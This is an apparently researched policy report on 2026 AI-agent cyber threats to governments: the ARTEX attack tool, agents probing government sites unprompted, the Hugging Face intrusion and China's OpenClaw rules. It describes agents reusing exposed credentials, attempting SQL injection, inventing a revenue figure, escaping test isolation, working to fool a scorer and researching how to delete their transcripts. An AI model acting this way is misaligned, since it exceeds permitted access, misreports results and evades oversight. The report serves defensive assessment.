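ARTEX users range from spies to ordinary criminals. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to a China-aligned group it calls Storm-0940. A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX together with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. The group stole about 8.2 million records. The security company CrowdStrike says an espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. iAfrica reports at least nine compromises in that campaign, while The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. The higher figure may include targets that the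 group attacked but did not breach.

Amazon recorded another use of ARTEX on decoy systems it runs to attract attackers. In the most prominent campaign, attackers stole keys for commercial AI models and used them to run agents that searched for more keys. Such attackers have little reason to spare an organisation that holds no secrets, because they can still steal the model keys that an official's agent stores on a laptop.

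### What the European Commission and CISA have confirmed

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October 2026 and took several applications offline as a precaution. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 19 November that the attack was "an AI generated cyber campaign" using a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He would not name the tool or the attacker. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, had detected ARTEX. CERT-EU had said two weeks earlier that it had seen AI-driven activity against the bodies it protects, "highly likely" involving ARTEX.

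The applications reportedly included a medical reimbursement system and Sysper, which Commission staff use for payslips and time management, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole". That wording leaves open whether the attackers took data about some of them.

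In its own alert on 30 November, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar programs at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA gave no count and named no agency. An incident also need not be a successful break-in.

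### The reported breaches of American agencies

On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that China-linked hackers were probably behind recent breaches of a US government intelligence-analysis system, an FBI database and the Department of Agriculture. The public evidence differs between the three.

The CIA and other intelligence agencies use the first system to analyse open-source intelligence, including social media posts, satellite imagery and data sold by commercial brokers. One unnamed person told the Associated Press that the system was unclassified, that the breach involved no classified information and that the agencies had resolved the problem, according to KSL's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems", according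 to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence agencies CIA and ODNI hit by cybersecurity breach*. HeadTopics' *CIA and ODNI Confirm Cybersecurity Breach in Open-Source Intelligence System* reports that both agencies confirmed the breach, but the CIA declined to comment to The New York Times.

Even on an unclassified system, an intruder who sees what analysts search for may learn which governments and military developments interest them. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026), Ben Bernstein, a manager at Huntress, made this point to the news site Nextgov and added that subjects missing from the searches could indicate blind spots.

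The second system is the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to check for fugitives, missing people and stolen property. President Trump acknowledged the hack in a call with Fox News, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, discussed it on television. The FBI did not respond to news organisations' requests for comment, according to WPXI's *FBI investigates apparent hack of law enforcement database* (2026). A former FBI official, speaking to CNN, worried less about theft than about whether intruders could alter the records that officers rely on, though no report says this happened.

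A cybersecurity incident at the Department of Agriculture in November took some internal applications offline, and an employee confirmed the disruption. The New York Post later reported outages in the online systems the department uses to pay farmers.

The table separates what officials have acknowledged from the claims that rest on unnamed sources.

| System | Acknowledged publicly | From unnamed sources only |
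|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' open-source analysis system (unclassified) | The intelligence director's office said classified systems and critical capabilities were unaffected | Details of the breach, the use of ARTEX and the link to China |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center | Trump and Clayton acknowledged a hack | The use of ARTEX and the link to China |
| Department of Agriculture systems | The department reportedly disclosed an incident that took applications offline | The use of ARTEX and the link to China |

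The unnamed officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had entered the intelligence system, but said only that such hackers "likely" attacked the FBI database with ARTEX, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The New York Times said it was unclear how serious any of the breaches were.

Inquisitr also relays the New York Post's view that the use of ARTEX in all three attacks was a major sign of Chinese involvement. This is weak evidence on its own because, although ARTEX has a Chinese author, anyone can download it, and the South Korean suspects show that criminals outside China do. The officials reportedly became more confident as they investigated, so they may have stronger unpublished evidence. Two sources told CNN in November that the intelligence breach did not appear related to the FBI hack, according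 to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since separate groups can use the same program.

The FBI's alert does not link ARTEX to any of these breaches or blame China for them, as Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* points out. The FBI issued the alert before the breaches became public, so the omission is weak evidence either way. Microsoft's findings about a China-aligned group using ARTEX against companies don't identify who broke into the government systems.

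China denies involvement. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington said the country "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities in accordance with the law" and objected to the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China", according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The public evidence reasonably supports treating ARTEX as a demonstrated threat to government networks in general. The American breaches are weaker evidence of what an agent did once inside, because nobody has published how the attackers got in or how they divided the work between people and software.

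### What models can do in tests

Tests on simulated networks avoid this uncertainty, because the testers know exactly how much help a model received. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs such tests. *The AI Security Landscape*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, draws on the Institute's work. It concludes that the most advanced agents can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. The forum describes the newest models as continuing a long-term trend rather than making a sudden jump. Models have nonetheless improved quickly. According to Axios, the testing company Irregular Labs said in late 2025 that models were getting better at constructing attacks and at combining several vulnerabilities into one, whereas only 18 months earlier they had struggled with basic logic and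 had limited coding skills.

A model that does well in a simulation may still be unable to take over a ministry's systems. The designers of a test network normally make sure that at least one route leads to the goal, whereas a defended state network may have no usable route. Setting off alarms doesn't hinder a model if a test has no security team to respond, but the staff of a defended network may notice a burst of failed logins and disconnect the computer. ARTEX in particular generates conspicuous traffic. Testers can also give a model more time and computing power than an attacker would spend on one target.

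Real targets can be easier than a test in other ways. An attacker can try many ministries and pursue only the ones it gets into, and a real network may contain a server that nobody has updated for years. Simulations therefore show what a model can do without human help, but not how likely it is to get into a particular government network.

### New methods or greater speed and scale

CISA says that programs like ARTEX "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers or the vulnerabilities they target. Instead, the programs let attackers work faster, attack more organisations and try more routes. Most of the public cases support this. The group that used Claude Code relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools. ARTEX typically bombards its targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US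 agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*.

Anthropic puts more weight on what the agents add. It analysed flagged accounts using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and gave the 2025 campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used only about as many techniques as medium-risk actors. They differed from those actors in having software that let an agent link the stages of an attack. Anthropic argues that ATT&CK has no adequate category for this, or for an agent that changes course mid-attack without human instruction.

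CISA mostly describes the methods attackers use to get in, while Anthropic mostly describes how agents coordinate the steps. Agents exploit a stolen password or an unpatched server the same way people do. CISA's description is therefore more useful to a ministry deciding what to fix, because the ministry already knows how to look for those weaknesses. Anthropic's is more useful for judging how dangerous an attacker is, because counting techniques would underrate a group with good automation. Models that reliably found unknown flaws would change the methods too, because defenders can't patch a flaw they don't know about.

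Greater scale also changes who is likely to become a target. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents make it practical to examine even an obscure organisation's old applications and forgotten web addresses closely, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). The ConnectWise figures illustrate how attackers benefit from scale. An attacker who compromised 7% of 30 organisations would breach about two, while the same rate across 2,250 would give almost 160.

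For now, these programs give up stealth to gain speed. That suits a criminal who wants to steal data and leave better than a foreign intelligence service that hopes to read a ministry's mail for years. Such a service might use agents to find a way in and then have people continue quietly. Anthropic saw signs that the group behind the 2025 campaign passed its access to other teams in this way. Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The New York Times that China's security services are often among the first to adopt a better hacking tool.

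This route now deserves a higher likelihood in the private office's threat model than it did before 2025. The increase is largest for neglected systems around the office, such as an old visitor-booking site or a contractor's support portal. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against such systems, and an intruder could use one to start working towards the aide's laptop.

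## Agents that enter government systems without being told to

In 2026, AI agents also tried to get into government systems without an attacker directing them. Most were looking for public information, such as a statistic or an old record. OpenAI has admitted that some of the agents were its own, and outside researchers have traced others to the company with varying confidence. In the most serious government case, an agent reached non-public files on an Australian health-statistics portal.

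### How a search becomes an attempted break-in

An agent's runtime passes an error message back to the model in the same way as a successful result. If a website refuses a request, the model can respond by naming another address or tool. A person looking for a school statistic might give up or phone the department, but an agent can try dozens of alternatives within minutes, including some that a person would recognise as off limits.

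*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, describes an agent that tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics on 6 March. When a plain request for the figures failed, the agent turned to a web-page-to-text converter. Its last attempt was to hide a short program inside a web address and have urlquery.net run it. This free service opens suspicious links in its own browser so that security staff don't have to. Agents used it to reach parts of the internet that their own restrictions blocked.

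In late May, an agent trying to retrieve a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library sent seven probes for security flaws after its normal requests failed, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Exame's *O ChatGPT pode hacker governos?* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent could not find an American county's revenue, so it used a password that someone had left exposed online. When that failed too, the agent invented a figure and presented it as real.

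Training may encourage agents to enter systems without being told to. Developers often train agents by setting them many tasks and rewarding correct answers. Unless the developer also checks the method, an agent that gets the answer by bypassing a barrier earns the same reward as one that finds it on an open page. Cable and colleagues saw agents doing simple look-ups in November 2025, getting around access limits by March and trying to defeat security by May. They consider this progression consistent with agents learning the behaviour over several training runs, but say it doesn't prove that they did.

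Agents make these attempts on official websites because the sites hold the answers they need. OpenAI said that models doing research often go to "authoritative sources of public information", according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Official statistics also make good test questions because there is usually one correct figure that a program can check. Many government sites make that figure harder to get by using search forms, requiring registration or blocking bots.

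### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model in training got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme and medicines. Mint reports that the model was doing public medical research online. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the model had access to both public and non-public files. Officials said the portal holds no individual medical information and that the intrusion did not compromise the underlying Medicare systems. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet, reports that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records.

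OpenAI found the access while investigating a later incident. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access occurred. The dates suggest that the agency had not noticed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the access public on 23 September, and the government began an investigation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was prioritising them by severity.

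The Ukrainian outlet Channel 24 reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but that nobody has made public what those files were or how the agent got in. The main uncertainty is therefore whether it defeated a serious defence or found a barely protected server, which outsiders can't tell without those details.

Two days later, agents looking for pharmaceutical data tried to exploit the website of another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A Cloudflare firewall blocked them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that they then took the file from the institute's pre-production server, a copy of the site used to test changes before release. The agents bypassed the bot controls but gained nothing confidential, because the file was public. Cable and colleagues think this case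 probably overlaps with the one Albanese announced, but the dates and websites differ, and it is unclear how many separate intrusions the government is referring to.

### The SEC and the Census Bureau

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed two cases from that summer involving the American federal government. In the first, its agents took public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They then posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*). OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to the agency's data (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The SEC agreed that nobody had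 accessed non-public information.

In the Census Bureau case, an OpenAI agent found developer credentials online and used them to get data that was already public. The credentials were keys that identify developers to the bureau's API, an interface through which programs can request data. The Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, said the agent had obtained no private data. The Los Angeles Times links the keys to the Education Department, but Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* and Hindustan Times both link them to the Census Bureau. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* also mentions exposed keys that an agent reused to get Census data, so the Census version is probably right.

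These two cases did little harm, but the Census case is more worrying because the agent used someone else's access. A stolen or forgotten key works the same way whether it is for public statistics or a personnel database.

### The Education Department and the Canadian archives

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), a second report for Transluce dated 30 September, gives evidence for two further cases. The evidence comes from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages on request. Agents had sent their requests through this feature, and the archive had kept copies.

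On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the US Education Department's civil rights data site. The data match a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of search tasks that Google published. The question asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students who reported race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. A person could answer it with a few look-ups, so the volume makes more sense if many agents were attempting it at once.

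The site identifies each state by a number in the web address. Over 40 seconds, the agents tried odd values for that number, including zero, a negative number and an empty space. They then added a condition that is always true, a standard SQL injection technique meant to make a database ignore its normal filter, but the attempt failed. The researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning, so they could not tell what the odd values were for. The researchers told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt, and the department found no effect on its website or databases.

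The archive recorded 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The agents were apparently looking for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attack code, but these attempts apparently failed. TechRadar reports that the probes seem to have returned empty pages and that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security saw no indication of a compromise.

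Cable and colleagues also list aggressive but less hostile activity at sites belonging to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the SEC, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and agencies in five states. According to TechRadar, one agent tried to register for a key at the Bureau of Economic Analysis under the name "OpenAI Research". The researchers found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information in either of the two datasets they used.

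### What OpenAI admits and what Transluce attributes to it

The public accounts often run these cases together, although the evidence that OpenAI was responsible varies a good deal.

| Government site and date in 2026 | What the agents reached | OpenAI's position | Transluce's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | Public and non-public files | Acknowledged | Thinks its own Australian finding probably overlaps |
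| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 20–21 June | A public file on a test server | Confirmed that a related group of agents was its own | Directly linked to that group |
| SEC, summer | Public information, which agents then reposted | Admitted | Lists the SEC among the agencies that agents probed |
| Census Bureau, summer | Public data, through credentials found online | Admitted | Reports activity at the Commerce Department |
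| Education Department, 17 June | No non-public data found | Was still investigating in late September | Agents appear to be OpenAI's |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | No non-public data found | Was looking into it | No confident attribution |

The related group of agents had used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board from late May. Researchers first linked these agents to OpenAI on circumstantial evidence. According to the technology news site TNW, roughly half the accounts had names that implied a link to the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. OpenAI later confirmed the link. This confirmation gives some support to the researchers' method, which in the case of the Australian institute relied on shared targets, tactics and timing.

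For the Education Department, the best evidence of who sent the requests is that more than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those matched the DeepSearchQA question. Anyone could have added that tag, though an impostor would have had little apparent reason to do so while looking up school counsellors. In the Canadian case, the only evidence is similar tactics and timing. Other companies' models behave similarly. A volunteer post from October, listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, describes MiniMax, GLM and xAI's Grok models trying to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. The post did not establish that any of them succeeded.

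There may also be cases that neither side has found. In June, agents created a disposable email address and tried to open an account at urlquery.net, where account holders can keep their scans private, so Cable and colleagues cannot rule out successful attempts that don't appear in the public records. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of organisations but generally withholds their names. Huamani and Burke report that the company says a notification does not mean there was a security incident, so a count of notifications would overstate the number of break-ins.

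### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious known case involved a company rather than a government. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's isolation measures failed, and the agents reached the open internet. They obtained credentials, ran commands and spent days moving through parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the agents also stole data and that Hugging Face itself detected the attack.

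METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to have no contact with one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. They seemed mainly interested in how their test's scoring program worked, because they were looking for a way to fool it. They also researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts.

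Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on this work. Their scope did not include the company's own investigation or its plans to fix the problem, so their account is strong on what the agents did but weaker on why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner.

### Misaligned goals, careless tests, weak websites or scraping

OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face intrusion as mainly a security problem. It later concluded that the cause was "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and it now puts the government incidents in the same category. A misaligned model, in this sense, acts in ways its developer did not intend or permit. The intrusion fits this description well because the test was supposed to measure hacking skill, and hundreds of agents worked on deceiving the scorer instead.

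In the government cases, the agents' methods were misaligned. The agent in the Education Department case apparently kept to the question it had been given but ignored limits that any official would take for granted. CPO Magazine similarly describes agents in several intrusions during security tests as "doggedly pursuing" the goal that testers had set. The invented county revenue looks more like the result of a misaligned goal, because the agent gave up on finding the answer and tried to look as if it had succeeded.

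Others blame the people running the tests. A commentator at Techlore suspects that the truth in most such stories is closer to "We made basic mistakes and it's easier to blame the AI model". A good deal of evidence supports this. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for the Hugging Face test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its analysis of the incident. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, a misconfiguration let a model onto the internet, where it exploited what OpenAI called a basic vulnerability in a real website.

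The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar failure. It gave its test agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and the institute's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action" by agents against real people and organisations. According to CPO Magazine, nobody had been monitoring the agents as they worked. But earlier models had been given internet access for some time without attempting a real attack. The testing conditions stayed roughly the same while the models changed, so careless testing can't be the whole explanation.

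It also fits the government cases less well. Agents doing web research need the web, so no tester made a mistake by connecting them. The developer failed by putting too few limits on how agents could use the connection and by taking months to find out what they had done.

Weak websites help to explain why some attempts worked, but they explain little about why agents made them. The Australian institute protected its main site from bots but left a file within reach on its test server, and somebody had left working Census credentials where an agent could find them. But agents also attacked the Education Department, the Canadian archives, the university and Data USA, which all seem to have withstood the attacks.

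A sceptic could also call all of this web scraping, the automated copying of websites that has gone on for decades. Library and Archives Canada says in *Technical strain affecting our search tools* that automated bots sometimes access its resources hundreds of times a minute. At that rate, 899 requests would take less than ten minutes and would hardly stand out. The 200,000 requests to the Education Department come to about 140 a minute if spread over the whole day, which is also within an ordinary scraper's range.

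The SEC case fits this description best, apart from the reposting, and much of the activity at the other listed agencies may fit it too. But a scraper usually runs a fixed program that collects whatever it can. When refused access, it would not normally look for someone else's password or attack the database. The 13 hostile requests to the Canadian archives are therefore much better evidence of something new than the other 886 requests.

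Misalignment best explains why agents with harmless tasks attempted break-ins, and poor supervision explains why the agents could continue for so long. The route into the Medicare portal is not public, so that case could involve any mixture of misalignment, poor supervision and weak security.

### What follows for internal and classified networks

All the government systems in these cases could be reached from the internet, and most existed to publish information. The cases show that an agent with an ordinary task may attack a public website, but they don't show one getting from there into a ministry's office network. The Medicare case comes closest because it involved an internal server, but without knowing where that server was located, an assessor can't say what else the agent could have reached from it.

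The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence about internal networks, because the agents there did carry out lateral movement. A ministry should be careful about applying it directly, since those agents had a hacking task, reduced safeguards and hundreds of collaborators, and an agent looking up medicine statistics has none of these. The intrusion does show what such agents can do once something leads them to attack, and mundane tasks can lead them to try, as they did in the government cases.

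An agent already inside a network may be more likely to cause trouble than one arriving from outside. Suppose an aide in a minister's private office asks an agent for last year's travel costs, but the agent can't open the finance folder. It finds a password that a colleague once sent in an email and uses it to open the folder, which might hold much more than travel costs. This resembles the Census case, except that the agent starts inside the network. Irregular argues that an autonomous agent may take offensive action against its own owner without instructions. No public case shows this happening in a government, and Irregular's business is testing AI systems, but the argument relies only on behaviour that agents have already shown elsewhere.

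There is no public evidence on whether agents have tried to bypass controls on classified networks. If an agent installed behind an air gap did so, an outside lab like Transluce could not find the traces, because they would never reach a public archive.

Several specialists interviewed by Nextgov/FCW expect an accidental intrusion into a federal system. Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor put the odds at seven in ten. Leslie Nielsen of Mimecast, another security company, pointed to old infrastructure and to contractors whose staff use both commercial and federal systems. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, thought such an incident could begin with a test that an agency had itself authorised. These are informal judgements, some from people whose companies sell security products, and Boehm's estimate has no stated method.

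Most of those interviewed nevertheless said that agents have not made existing security practice obsolete. They saw familiar methods, such as stealing credentials and moving between connected systems, as CISA did with ARTEX. Ben Bernstein of Huntress said an incident of this kind would unfold much like one carried out by a person. David Weston, who heads agentic security at Microsoft, said everyone needs to follow the same fundamentals whatever the target. The interviewees did accept that agents persist where a person might decide a target was not worth the effort. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who sits on OpenAI's board, was more concerned and called the episode "an inflection point".

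The government cases mostly support the view that existing practice works where agencies apply it. The Education Department's site resisted an old attack that has an equally old defence. Cancelling exposed keys would have stopped the Census agent, and putting the same controls on the test server would probably have stopped the Australian one. Agencies did worse at detection. Outside researchers told the Education Department about the attempt months later, and in the Medicare case the developer told the agency. Requests sent through a web archive or a link-scanning service would also be harder to trace, because they would appear to come from that service.

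These cases cast the most doubt on the common practice of ranking systems by how much an attacker would want their contents. Officials have confirmed that an agent reached non-public files on only one of the government systems discussed here, a portal of medicine statistics that would be of little use to a spy. An agency that publishes authoritative figures should expect agents to look for them, and should check what else is stored on the same server.

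## Deciding whether to ban, restrict or admit agents

A ministry can decide which agents its own staff may run, but not which ones outsiders send to its websites. It can ban agents on every device staff use for work, including their own phones, or only on office devices. It can also require staff to ask for approval first, allow agents for low-risk tasks only, or allow them generally and rely on controls. Governments used some version of each of these five policies in 2026, and different state bodies in China were using several of them in the same week.

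### What favours each choice

A strict ban makes the most sense where a leak would do lasting harm, such as on a classified network or in an office that handles negotiating positions. The assessor should consider everything the agent could reach, however harmless its task sounds. An agent that only books meeting rooms can expose a minister's papers if it runs under an account that can open them.

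A ministry also needs to monitor what its agents do. Najyb Al Maskari, the Abu Dhabi cybersecurity official, told Khaleej Times that people often build agents and then leave them to run, and that significant problems arise when they do. Najwa Aaraj, who heads the emirate's Technology Innovation Institute, said an agent that nobody can monitor in real time is malware. Malware is hostile by design, so this is an exaggeration, but it suggests a reasonable test. A ministry isn't ready to run an agent if its security team couldn't tell the agent's ordinary work from a hijacker's.

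The work an agent does has to be worth the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest that organisations consider whether they could cut back or drop a low-value process. If an aide wants an agent to compile a weekly report that nobody reads, cancelling the report saves more time than automating it and adds no risk.

A ban also depends on people following it. Staff are more likely to use a tool secretly when it is free, they have heard that it works, and the ministry offers nothing similar. OpenClaw was already popular in China by 6 March 2026, when nearly 1,000 people queued at Tencent's headquarters for help installing it, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026).

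| Choice | Conditions that favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all devices used for work | Very sensitive information, little monitoring, and an employer with authority over personal phones | Hard to enforce outside the office |
| Ban on office devices | A sensitive network and IT staff who control what people install | Staff may move work to their own devices |
| Prior approval | Needs that vary between teams, and assessors who can answer quickly | Slow answers encourage hidden use, and old approvals go out of date |
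| Low-risk tasks only | Useful routine work that staff can separate from sensitive data | The agent's access may exceed its task |
| General admission | Valuable work in many offices, constant monitoring and a reliable way to shut agents down | One flaw or hostile email can affect many offices |

A ministry can make different choices for different teams. It could ban agents in the minister's office, admit them for the team that runs its public website, and ask everyone else to apply for permission.

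### China's warnings of February and March 2026

On 5 February, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that its monitoring had found OpenClaw installations whose default or careless settings left them open to attack. The ministry called for stronger precautions but did not ban OpenClaw, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*.

By 8 March, an account affiliated with the National Administration of State Secrets Protection had urged government agencies to be extremely cautious, citing a rapid rise in downloads from Chinese internet addresses and heavy readership of the program's Chinese documentation. The post had less force than an order, but it addressed government agencies directly, unlike the industry ministry's alert.

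The National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued its own alert on 10 March, listing four main risks. Attackers could hide instructions in a web page to trick the agent into revealing the system keys on a user's device. They could also exploit publicly known vulnerabilities, according to Jiang's *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) lists the other two risks as accidental deletion of data and malicious plugins.

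In *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice to staff and students, Shanghai Jian Qiao University warns that an agent may misunderstand an instruction and then delete or send out emails, important data or passwords, especially if it runs on a small or outdated model. The university also warns that people who charge to install OpenClaw may plant malware in the process.

The emergency team advised users to tighten network controls, check where plugins come from and install security updates. These steps help with known vulnerabilities and malicious plugins, but much less with hidden instructions or the agent's own mistakes. An employer who took all four risks seriously therefore had a reason to go further.

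News of restrictions on state employees broke on 11 March. Two days later, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that agents might ignore their users' instructions or act without permission. Zhao reports that it recommended letting agents run only commands on an approved list. About a week after the emergency team's alert, the Ministry of State Security issued "guidelines on raising lobsters"; "raising lobsters" is the Chinese nickname for using OpenClaw. According to Asia Times, the ministry told users to treat the agent as a digital employee and warned that malicious plugins could steal data more stealthily than traditional trojans.

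On 22 March, the emergency team's coordination centre and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that individuals were advised to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, to avoid everyday work computers, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. The two bodies evidently expected people to keep using the program. But for a civil servant with one office computer, following this advice would be nearly the same as a ban on office devices.

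### The notices to agencies and state banks

The strictest Chinese measures are the least well documented. Bloomberg reported them first, in a story carried by The Star as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, and Reuters published its own account the same day. Both relied on unnamed sources. The industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies did not immediately answer either agency's questions.

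| Reported measure | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Warnings to government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on office devices | Unnamed sources of both Bloomberg and Reuters |
| A ban for certain employees on office computers and on personal phones that use the company's network | Some of Bloomberg's sources |
| An instruction to some employees of state-owned companies not to use it even on personal devices | One of Reuters' two sources |
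| A ban for the families of military personnel | One of Bloomberg's sources |
| Prior approval, without an outright ban | Bloomberg's sources |
| Advice not to install it, without a ban | Reuters' other source, who worked at a government agency |

The notices probably existed, since two news agencies reported them from their own sources. The sources described different rules, which suggests that ministries and companies wrote their own or that the central authorities set different levels of restriction. Reuters said it was unclear how widespread the ban was, and at least one government agency only cautioned its staff, so it is too simple to say that China banned OpenClaw for officials.

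The claim about military families needs the most caution because it comes from a single person. It is plausible because a relative's agent could reveal a soldier's movements. But an employer has little practical control over a spouse's laptop, and the report doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the rule.

Some of the notices also told employees who had already installed OpenClaw to inform their superiors, who would arrange security checks and possibly remove it. The issuers evidently thought unapproved agents might already be on the network.

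### Why local governments subsidised the same software

While state banks were receiving these notices, local governments were offering money to companies that built products on OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed awards of up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for developers who contributed important code, Global Times reports. Other cities, including Wuxi, announced multimillion-yuan subsidies.

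The local governments presented these subsidies as a way to carry out "AI plus", a national plan to spread AI through the economy. Under the plan, the State Council wants adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027, according to an official interview translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. A district that helps a start-up can claim progress towards that target, but would bear little of the harm if the start-up's product later leaked a bank's data.

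Much of the apparent contradiction disappears if the central authorities were restricting agents in state offices while local governments were promoting them in business. That division explains the Longgang awards, but not every case. A research centre under Shenzhen's health commission ran an OpenClaw training session for thousands of people. Another Shenzhen district, Futian, had used OpenClaw to build an agent for civil servants, which a state-owned newspaper reported three days before news of the restrictions. Reuters could not establish whether the restrictions would end such projects.

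The evidence better supports a distinction between agents that an office builds and manages and agents that employees install themselves. The warnings mostly concerned software with loose settings and broad access on individuals' computers. A district's IT department could in principle tighten those settings. But Futian's agent would still have any OpenClaw weaknesses that its developers hadn't fixed, and official approval doesn't make a model more resistant to a hostile email.

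Security risks can also spread from business to government. A subsidised start-up may later sell its agent to a ministry, or to a contractor that manages the ministry's computers. If the subsidy rules include no security conditions, the government may be paying for software that its own security agencies would reject.

### The rules for agents of May 2026

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that on 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's economic planning body and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents. The guidelines cover agents in general and promote their use as much as they restrict it. The 19 areas of application include government services, where the regulators want agents to help process applications for official approval and answer policy questions at any hour. They also want agents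 in the courts and in public safety.

The regulators separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the decisions an agent makes alone and to overrule them. For a ministry, this means deciding in advance which actions belong in each group. For example, an agent might file a public document alone, need authorisation to email another department, and have no authority to approve a payment.

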